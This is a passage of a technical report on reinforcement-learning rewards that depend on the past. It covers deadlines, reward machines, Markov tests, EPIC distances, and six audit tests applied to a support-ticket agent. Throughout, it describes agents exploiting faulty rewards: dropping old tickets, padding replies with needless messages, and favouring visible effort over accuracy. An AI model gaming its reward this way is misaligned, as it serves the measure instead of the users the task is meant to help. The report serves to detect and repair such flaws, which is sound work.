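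If $p_t$ is the share of tokens that mature before time $t$ and $\tau_t$ is their average delay, giving up at $t$ earns

$$\frac{10\,p_t}{\tau_t p_t+t(1-p_t)+2}$$

cents per second. With delays of up to 20 seconds, a player who always gives up after 10 earns 0.53 cents per second and one who never gives up earns 0.83. In the version with a few very long delays, the best time to give up is 2.22 seconds. The prize is the same in both versions, so no bonus for persistence could be right for both. The player needs correct beliefs about the delays and a view of the time already waited, which a progress bar supplied.

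Behaviour that looks like a sunk-cost bias may therefore have another cause, and information is not the only possible one. In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) examined a finding that people, rats and mice were more likely to complete a wait the longer they had already waited, even when the time left was the same. They simulated an agent whose willingness to wait fluctuated at random and did not depend on the time invested. The agent produced the same pattern because it had usually already abandoned the trials on which it started out less willing to wait.

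A simpler example shows the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of quitting each second on half its trials and a 50% chance on the other half. At the start, its average chance of staying for another second is 70%. Among trials that have lasted three seconds, the average is 84%, although the agent's chance of quitting hasn't changed within any trial.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an experiment on mice that avoided this problem by varying the past while holding the future fixed. Mothers whose litters had just shrunk from eight pups to four defended the remaining pups against an intruder no more fiercely than mothers who had raised only four from the start.

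### Targets, budgets and deadlines

The proof that past terms cancel applies only when the reward adds them to whatever comes later. Some goals depend on the past and the future in a way that can't be written as such a sum. Suppose an agent wins if it ends with at least 10 points, and in each round it can take 2 points for certain or gamble on a 30% chance of 6. The gamble averages 1.8, so an agent that maximises its average score always takes the 2.

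With two rounds left and a total of 6, the agent that needs 10 should also take the safe points in both rounds, which guarantees a win. Gambling first would lower its chance to 51%. With a total of 4, the agent would reach only 8 by playing safe twice. Taking the safe points first and then gambling wins 30% of the time, while gambling in both rounds wins 51% of the time. The two cases offer the same bets and differ only in the points already banked.

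If the agent starts with 4 or 6 equally often and can't see which, its best policy is to gamble twice, which wins 51% of the time. An agent that sees its total can win 75.5% of the time.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) handles such goals by *stock augmentation*, which adds a running total of past rewards to the state. The methods it studies work out the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. It cites a 2024 finding that without the stock, for tasks of fixed length and no discounting, such methods can optimise only exponential utilities. The reason is visible in the algebra. If $c$ is the total so far, $x$ is what is still to come and $a$ is above zero, then

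$$-e^{-a(c+x)}=e^{-ac}\cdot\big(-e^{-ax}\big).$$

The past now multiplies every option's value by the same positive factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. A rule such as "win if $c+x\ge 10$" can't be factored this way, so the ranking can depend on $c$.

Budgets are simpler, since past spending just removes options. An agent that has spent 6 out of 10 can't buy a test that costs 5. It has to see how much is left to plan its next steps, but the designer doesn't need to charge it again for the 6.

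Deadlines change how much risk is worth taking. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, by Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, gives the example of a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car up one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit in time.

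If the driver is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking gives an 80% chance of reaching it, against 50% for staying in the queue. With two steps left, the driver should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails, which gives a 50% + 50% × 80% = 90% chance. Overtaking at once gives 80% + 10% × 80% = 88%. Pardo and colleagues trained one PPO agent that observed the time left, and it adjusted its risks accordingly. Five agents that did not observe the time left each settled on a fixed mix of cautious and dangerous actions for each position.

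### Aims with different discount rates

An agent may serve several aims, or several people, that discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how this can go wrong with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of work earns 0.3 with γ = 0.9, and a day of play earns 0.5 with γ = 0.5. The agent values a plan by adding up its value under both aims:

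| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent repeats this calculation every day, it will keep playing and end up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected value, that it ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow, and that it is indifferent between two plans whenever they serve each of its aims equally well. Under these assumptions, a reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot combine aims with arbitrary discount rates. Roughly, if some plans serve one aim equally well, the combined ranking of those plans has to follow the other aim's discount rate. The same argument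 applies with the aims swapped, so the two rates would have to be equal.

Pitis's remedy is to expand the state, at the cost of one extra parameter per aim. For work and play, the required reward follows from taking 0.9 as the common discount factor and moving the difference into the reward. Let $w_t$ be 1 on working days and $p_t$ be 1 on days of play. The combined value is then

$$\sum_t 0.9^t\left[0.3\,w_t+0.5\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{t}p_t\right].$$

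Play is worth 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and less on each later day, while work is always worth 0.3. The agent plays once and then works, as it planned. The weight on play depends on elapsed time, so it is a backward-looking term by definition. Here it makes the agent stick to its own best plan.

The drawback is that the agent must always follow the priorities set on the first day. By the eleventh day, play is worth 0.0014. If "play" stands for the wishes of a person with little patience, the agent will soon ignore that person almost entirely, however strongly they feel at the time. Pitis therefore also discusses a scheme that gives up some consistency over time to treat later generations more fairly.

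### What an agent without a clock learns

In all these cases the designer has to add a summary of the past to what the agent observes, which is called *state augmentation*. The summary only has to contain the parts of the history that affect later rewards and outcomes, and the agent must be able to update it from one step to the next. Examples include a clock, a running score, and the time since each button was pressed.

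Pardo and colleagues test an agent that can't observe how much time is left, in a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and a prize of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, staying put subtracts nothing, and an episode ends after three steps. An agent that starts more than three moves from both prizes can't reach either, so it should stay where it is.

Their agents used Q-learning, which updates the value of an action partly from the estimated value of the next state, a practice called *bootstrapping*. With a separate table of values for each time step, the agent learned the best policy. Without a clock, the same cell is sometimes the end of the road and sometimes not. A third of the updates for a cell come from the last step, when nothing follows, and the rest include the value of the next cell. For a cell that isn't next to a prize, the estimate settles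 at

$$v(s)=-1+\tfrac{2}{3}\gamma\max_{s'}v(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the neighbouring cells.

The cell beside the large prize is worth 49. At γ = 0.99, the formula gives 31.3 for a cell two moves away, 19.7 for three moves and 12.0 for four. An agent four moves away cannot reach the prize, but it expects 12.0 from moving and only 7.9 from staying, so it makes three useless moves and loses 3.

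The best policy in this grid doesn't need a clock, since the agent could learn to move only from cells within three moves of a prize. But the missing clock causes an error during learning. Pardo and colleagues note that methods that learn from complete returns, without bootstrapping, avoid this error. Those methods would still fail on tasks like the queue of cars, where the right action in the same place depends on the time left.

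Giving the agent a clock is the wrong remedy if the time limit exists only for convenience in training. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards in episodes of 300 steps. When it could observe the time left, it learned to throw itself forwards at the end to gain a little distance, which is useless if the goal is to keep hopping. For such tasks, they leave out the clock and still bootstrap when an episode reaches the time limit, as if it had continued. A robot they trained this way on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

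State augmentation does not correct a mistaken reward either. If the reward penalises a pump robot every hour for all past hours, the robot will use a clock to give up at exactly the hour when the faulty reward favours giving up.

### Reward machines

When the reward depends on which events have happened, a *reward machine* can track them. It is a small automaton, a set of labelled states with rules for moving between them, that runs alongside the environment. For the earlier task with the key and the treasure, the machine needs only two states, "no key" and "key". Picking up the key moves the machine from the first state to the second, and reaching the treasure earns a reward only in the second. The agent observes the machine's state as well as its own position, so the reward no longer depends on anything hidden.

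An ordinary reward machine records the order of events but not the time between them. *About Time* (Majumdar, Raha and colleagues, December 2025) adds clocks. Its *timed reward machines* can test a clock against a limit, reset it, and penalize time spent in a state. The agent chooses each action and how long to wait before taking it.

In the paper's main example, a taxi has to drive slowly through heavy traffic but pick up its passenger by time 14. A move without waiting takes one unit of time and costs 50. A slow move, in which the taxi waits one unit first, takes two units and costs 40, with 30 for the wait and 10 for the move. Picking up the passenger in time earns 500, and reaching the destination earns 800.

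Suppose the passenger is eight moves away. Eight moves and the pick-up take at least nine units, which leaves five to spare, so the taxi can make five moves slowly but must make the other three quickly. After each move, the right speed depends on how much of the spare time the taxi has used. Without the clock, the taxi's location would not show whether it still had time to drive slowly.

Adding clocks enlarges the problem by a limited amount. If no rule uses a time later than 14, the machine can treat all later times alike, so a clock that counts in whole units needs 16 values: 0 to 14, and "over 14". For continuous time, Majumdar and colleagues either divide it into short steps or steer the agent towards delays close to whole numbers. They also speed up learning by working out, after each step, what reward the agent would have received had it waited a different length of time.

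On the taxi task, agents with timed reward machines earned more reward than an agent with an ordinary one. But the ordinary version couldn't choose to wait, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing a clock and how much from being able to wait. The designer also has to know the rule to write the machine. If the rule exists only in people's judgements, a program has to learn it from data.

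## How to find and repair backward-looking terms

Most designers check a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This check can mislead, because *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that training can fail on a good reward function and an agent can behave well on a bad one. For example, suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. If A is available in every test, the agent always goes to A and the designer doesn't see the error. When A is unavailable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

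Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with research or course experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants set a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, and 83% did so by ranking how good the combinations were. One participant gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A penalty of 0.1 times a job's age probably comes from the same habit, since it looks like a fair measure of how bad the present moment is and causes problems only when it is added up over time.

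Trial and error did not correct such mistakes. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.07).

The six tests below therefore examine the reward function itself as far as possible. Several come from published work, but their order and the example are this report's own.

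### A support agent's reward

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle support tickets. When the agent resolves a ticket, it gets a reward of 10, plus 0.05 for every message it sent about that ticket, because the designer wants thorough replies. For each step it keeps a ticket open, it loses 0.1 times the ticket's age at the end of that step. It also loses 0.02 for each message it sends. Messages take no time, and the system allows five per step. The agent can drop a ticket at any moment, which earns nothing and stops the penalties. There is no discounting.

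### Test 1: list the terms and date their variables

For each term, the designer writes down which variables the code reads and when their values became fixed.

| Term | Variables | When fixed |
|---|---|---|
| +10 on resolution | Whether the ticket is now resolved | By the current action |
| −0.1 × age per step | Opening time; whether the ticket is still open | Opening time in the past; the rest by the current action |
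| +0.05 × messages on resolution | Message count; whether the ticket is now resolved | Most of the count in the past; the rest by the current action |
| −0.02 per message | Messages sent in this step | By the current action |

The age charge and the message bonus are the terms that may be backward-looking. This test takes minutes, but the designer has to apply it to the code, because a written description may not show whether a term is a running total or an increment, or which simulator's definition of "waiting time" it uses.

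A term on the list isn't necessarily a mistake. Booth and colleagues note that one algorithm in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward, where τ is the time since the agent last tried an action. That bonus is deliberately backward-looking, to make the agent explore.

### When nobody can read the reward function

A reward model has no lines of code to list, and an inherited system may have too many, so the designer can instead look in logged data for evidence that the reward depends on the past. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, use a simple sign called a *reward conflict*, in which the agent takes the same action in the same state and reaches the same next state, but receives a different reward. If the support logs record only "open, work, still open", the reward will be −0.5 on one occasion and −2.1 on another, so something the log doesn't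 record must affect it.

Their method then infers the hidden rule as a reward machine. It assigns each logged step to one of two hidden states and uses an optimisation program to check whether any assignment removes every conflict. If none does, it tries three states, then four. Among solutions with the same number of states, it picks the one with the fewest switches between them. In one test task, the penalty for cooking is 0.1 for a first turn and 0.3 for a second, a small example of a growing time penalty. The method recovered this rule in about 4 seconds of solving time. When the same task gave all its rewards in one sum at the end, the method took about 1,100 seconds, and a harder task of that kind had no stable solution after 100,000 seconds. Designers therefore have good reason to log every term at the step where it arises.

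The method needs discrete states and noise-free rewards. A charge that grows with every step would also need a new hidden state for each age, so only the search for conflicts is practical for the ticket reward. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) describes an earlier method that uses experiments selected during learning instead of logs, but it must be able to reset the environment.

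With noisy or continuous data, a statistical test for the *Markov property* can replace the search for conflicts. Data have this property if the present state and action predict what comes next as accurately as the whole history would. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, train one model to predict the next state from the present one and another to reconstruct the previous state from the present one. If the present state contains all the relevant information, the two models' errors are uncorrelated. If the test finds a correlation, the analyst adds one more past step to the state and repeats the test.

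On eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes, the test rejected states covering one, two and three hours and accepted four. A treatment policy based on four hours had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour, although eight hours came close at −54.9. The number of steps the test selects is only a guide. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that each test in such a series has some chance of a false alarm, so the series does not settle on the true number however much data there is.

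For an audit, the variables that the test predicts must include the reward. Shi and colleagues assume that the states and actions determine the reward. A hidden clock would violate this assumption, but adding the reward to the state removes the problem. They also assume that the agent's policy stayed fixed during data collection, so logs from the middle of training are unsuitable.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much two earlier steps improve a prediction of the next observation. Mysore added increasingly persistent noise to 16 combinations of task and algorithm. The score rose as the noise became more persistent in seven of them and fell in eight, mostly in simple tasks where the first stage of the method had already absorbed the noise. The method predicts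 only observations, so it would miss a history term that appears only in the reward.

A failed Markov test means the agent can't see something that matters. Passing the test doesn't show that the reward function is sound, because an agent that sees each ticket's age still drops old tickets.

### Test 2: hold the history fixed and vary the action

The designer saves the simulator's state at one decision, tries each available action from there, and records every suspect term until the episode ends. If a term takes the same values whichever action the agent chooses, it cancels out when the actions are compared, and the designer can ignore it at that decision.

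For a ticket of age 20, the agent's choice affects the age charge immediately, making it 2.1 in this step if the agent works on the ticket and 0 if it drops it. The choice affects the bonus for past messages only when the ticket is resolved, perhaps several steps later. The pump robot's choice affected its hourly charge only in the next hour, so a designer who compared a single step would have approved the charge.

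This test shows when a term can influence a choice, but not whether that influence is wanted, because every useful term influences a choice at some point.

### Test 3: give the agent two pasts with the same future

Now the designer holds the present and the possible futures fixed and changes only the past. Take two tickets that each need four more steps of work, one of age 20 and the other of age 30, with no messages sent. The remaining charges are

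$$2.1+2.2+2.3+2.4=9\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3.1+3.2+3.3+3.4=13.$$

The agent finishes the first ticket because doing so earns 10 − 9 = 1, and drops the second because finishing it would earn 10 − 13 = −3. The messages it could still send would add at most 0.6, too little to change either decision.

The message bonus fails as well. At age 25, the last four steps reduce the reward by 11, so the agent drops a ticket if it has sent no messages on it. If it has already sent 40 messages, resolving the ticket earns an extra 2, and the agent finishes it.

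Making the futures equal is difficult. A ticket that is still open after 30 steps of work may be harder, in which case it makes sense to treat it differently. In a simulator, the designer can set the clock and the message count by hand. With a language model, the two histories need the same length and form, like the matched searches that Xiao and Yu inserted. In tasks with a target or a budget, the two histories leave different amounts to earn or spend, so a different choice may be correct.

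An agent can pass this test and still have a faulty reward. The support agent sends five needless messages a step whether it has already sent 40 or none. The sophisticated car seller acted as if each day cost twice as much as it really did, however much it had already spent. An agent that can't see the clock can't react to the time, but the charge still distorts what it learns.

### Test 4: add up each term over whole episodes

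The ticket designer wanted to charge 0.1 for each step of waiting. A ticket that takes 24 steps should therefore cost 2.4. The actual charges add up to

$$0.1\,(1+2+\dots+24)=0.1\times\frac{24\times 25}{2}=30,$$

which is 12.5 times too much. The error grows with the length of the job, so the agent also avoids long jobs from the start. A new ticket that needs 16 steps costs 13.6. Even 80 needless messages would bring in only 2.4, so the agent drops the ticket on arrival.

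Adding up the reward terms for messages reveals the padding that the previous test missed. Twenty needless messages on a four-step ticket add 1.00 to the reward on resolution and subtract 0.40, a net gain of 0.03 per message.

A reward term can also add up to too little over an episode. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists reward functions from research on self-driving cars, including one from 2017 for CARLA, an open driving simulator. Its penalty for driving on the pavement is 2 times the *change* in the share of the car that overlaps it. A car that drives fully onto the pavement loses 2, and gets 2 back when it returns to the road. Without discounting, the total penalty is zero whether the car stayed there for one second or ten minutes. The speed term, 0.05 times the change in speed, adds up to 0.05 times (final speed minus starting speed), however fast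 the car went in between.

Knox turns the test into a design rule. The designer chooses the outcomes that matter and, for each one, finds a per-step quantity that adds up to that outcome's value over the whole episode.

A correct total is necessary but not sufficient. If each job is charged for its full duration on completion, the sum over finished jobs is correct, but an agent can avoid the charge by leaving jobs open. The designer should therefore include abandoned and interrupted episodes, and repeat the sum with the discount factor used in training. Discounting can remove more than designers expect. Knox calculates that at γ = 0.99, with ten decisions a second, a reward 23 seconds away counts for only a tenth of its value.

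### Test 5: solve a small version exactly

If a task is small enough, a computer can find the best policy without trial and error. *Value iteration* starts from a guess at each state's value. It then repeatedly replaces each value with that of the best action, counting the immediate reward and the current estimate for the next state, until the values stop changing. The resulting policy shows what the reward function encourages, unaffected by failures in learning.

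Suppose each step of the support agent's work has a one in eight chance of resolving the ticket, and leave out messages. Under the intended charge of 0.1 per step, the total charge averages 0.8 per ticket, and the agent works until it succeeds. Under the age charge, one more step at age $t$ adds a charge of $0.1(t+1)$, for an expected reward of 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The charge rises from 1.2 at the twelfth step to 1.3 at the thirteenth, so the agent gives up after 12 failed steps. The chance of 12 failures is $(7/8)^{12}$, or about 20%, so the agent abandons about one ticket in five, even though the next step is as likely to resolve the ticket as the first was.

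The small version has to include the hard cases. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to judge their participants' reward functions. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions led to the right behaviour, but this fell to 47% with food and water in opposite corners, because the wrong incentives had more time to add up on a longer walk. Similarly, a small version in which every ticket took exactly ten steps would show no dropped tickets, since the charges would come to 5.5.

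You can't tell from an exact solution whether a given algorithm will find the best policy. The best policy under the open-case charge is the right one, but PPO still built up enormous queues in three of the six business processes when trained with that charge.

### Test 6: rank a few episodes by hand

The last test needs no solver. The designer writes down a few possible episodes, orders them from best to worst, and checks whether their returns fall in the same order.

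Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows for finding a faulty reward. He and his colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return. A typical cause is a reward for progress that outweighs the crash penalty. For example, a car that gets +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for crashing ends with 3, while a parked car gets 0.

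Comparing gambles can reveal faults in a reward function that don't show up when comparing single episodes. Suppose a safe arrival returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These returns rank the outcomes sensibly. But driving with a probability $p$ of arriving safely, and otherwise crashing, is as good as staying parked when $10p-50(1-p)=0$, so $p=5/6$. An agent trained on this reward would choose to drive even if almost one drive in six ended in a crash.

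Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It takes every pair of episodes that a person has ranked and counts the pairs that the returns put in the same order ($P$) and in the opposite order ($Q$). If there are no ties, the coefficient is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Ties enlarge the denominator.

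Here are four ways of handling one new ticket, in the designer's order of preference:

| Handling | Original return | Return after the repair below |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve in 4 steps, 1 message | 9.03 | 9.58 |
| Resolve in 4 steps, 20 messages | 9.60 | 9.20 |
| Resolve in 20 steps, 1 message | −10.97 | 7.98 |
| Drop at once | 0 | 0 |

The original reward puts the first two in the wrong order, and also the last two. The other four of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33.

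A short list of episodes can be enough if they are varied. In the grid world with food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200. They then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The participants chose the better one 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the ranking came from the task's true score, so it was as accurate as a perfect expert's. A real expert who is impressed by effort might rank the episode with 20 messages first, and the coefficient would then favour the faulty reward function.

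### Automating the check

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient on a harder task, in which eleven practitioners set eight weights in the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of episodes and which episode in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were about 20 percentage points. Tuning still took many adjustments, averaging 44 per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

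They therefore made a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly. In three standard simulated tasks, reward models trained this way did as well as or better than those trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

This automates the choice of weights, but not the rest of the audit. The participants' weights applied to a fixed list of features, which the study assumed was sufficient. If such a list includes "age of the ticket" but not "steps since the last decision", the reward may still be faulty even with the best weights. A flexible reward model doesn't use such a list, but it can learn to favour effort from the people who rank the episodes.

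### Repairing the ticket reward

The age charge needs the same repair as the scheduling rewards, which is to penalize each increment of time instead of the accumulated total. The agent now loses 0.1 for every step a ticket is open. The designer removes the message bonus and keeps the 0.02 penalty. If the designer wants to reward difficult tickets more, the prize can depend on an estimate of difficulty made when the ticket arrives.

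Finishing a ticket that has four steps left earns 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 whether its age is 20 or 30, regardless of how many messages have been sent. The total step penalty for a 24-step ticket is 2.4, as intended. In the small version with a one in eight chance per step, a ticket is worth 9.2 at every age and the agent never gives up. Each needless message reduces the reward by 0.02, and all six pairs in the table of episodes are in the right order.

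Both repairs are necessary. If only the age charge is repaired, the agent finishes old tickets but still sends as many messages as the system allows, and removing only the bonus leaves it dropping old tickets. Lowering the bonus to 0.02 would only partly fix the problem, because needless messages would then have no net effect on reward, and completing a ticket with 100 messages already sent would still earn 2 more reward than completing one with none.

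The recheck also turns up two problems that the tests can't settle. First, dropping a ticket still stops the charge, so the agent will drop one that needs more than 100 further steps. If the customer's problem continues after that, the charge should run until somebody solves it. Second, an agent charged for every message may send too few, just as language models trained with a length penalty left out statements of uncertainty. The simulator has to reward useful messages in some way, such as by making the ticket more likely to be resolved.

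If a designer believes that old tickets are more urgent, the age-weighted charge can stay, provided that it continues after the agent drops a ticket. Dropping a ticket would then no longer reduce the total charge, and the charge would affect only which ticket the agent works on first.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

After a team repairs a reward or inherits several versions of one, it helps to know which versions encourage different behaviour. Comparing their values directly is misleading, because two rewards with very different values can encourage the same behaviour, for example if one adds potential-based shaping to the other.

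Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes such differences first. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random. If shaping has subtracted Φ(s) from the first term, it has also subtracted Φ(s) inside $-R(s,A,S')$, where the minus sign turns it into an addition, so the two cancel. The other terms remove the potential of the next state and any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

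To use EPIC in an audit, the designer needs a trusted reference reward and a state that includes every part of the past that either reward depends on. If the state includes a clock, EPIC will evaluate impossible moves because it combines states at random. For example, a ticket's age might jump from 30 to 5. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that such moves lie outside a learned reward's training data, so the values it gives them may be meaningless. The paper's own measure samples next states from the environment's real transitions, which keeps the moves more realistic, although some may still be impossible.

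*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The paper compares about 49,000 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measures how well each distance predicts the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and the dynamics-aware measure. Estimates from samples are much less exact. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance was 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0, and 1.71 between a reward and its opposite. Such estimates can therefore rank candidate repairs, but they can't confirm that a repair is correct.

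Because EPIC ignores shaping, it can also miss differences that affect behaviour. The charge on completion and the open-case charge differ only by potential shaping, so their EPIC distance is zero at γ = 1. However, only the charge on completion lets the agent avoid charges by leaving jobs open when an episode ends. The designer can find this difference by adding up the charges in interrupted episodes.

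### Faulty forms, their signs and their repairs

| Faulty form | Sign in behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time or a running total charged at every step | The agent gives up on old jobs, refuses long ones, or serves the longest waits first | Charge only the increment since the last decision |
| Full duration charged on completion | Old jobs stay open; the agent postpones | Charge every open job as time passes, including jobs open at the end |
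| Penalty for quitting that grows with past cost | The agent persists after bad news, or refuses to start | Use a fixed penalty or none |
| Completion bonus that grows with effort | Padding; work continues on poor prospects | Set the bonus in advance from an estimate of difficulty |
| Change in a running total that falls when a job leaves | With little discounting, the agent is indifferent to delay until the end | Keep finished jobs' waiting time in the total |
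| Penalty at every step for an earlier deviation from a baseline | The agent undoes its own work | Reward each step that the result lasts, or restart the baseline after a reward; neither works in every task |
| Reward for beating the last result, or a target that follows results | The agent alternates good and bad results, or holds back | Reward the result itself, or fix the target in advance |
| Whole session credited to each item | The recommender favours items that appear late in long sessions, or fills sessions with very short items | Credit only the time after an item appears, minus the usual remaining time |
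| Reward model that favours visible effort | Long answers with no gain in accuracy | Correct for length, then compare answers to the same prompt for new biases |
| Sum of step scores that include the quality of earlier steps | Many empty steps; the answer never comes | Use differences between scores, cap the scores at zero, or take the lowest one |
| Justified dependence on a past that the agent can't see | The same choice whatever the clock or total; erratic learning | Add the clock, total or count to the agent's observations |
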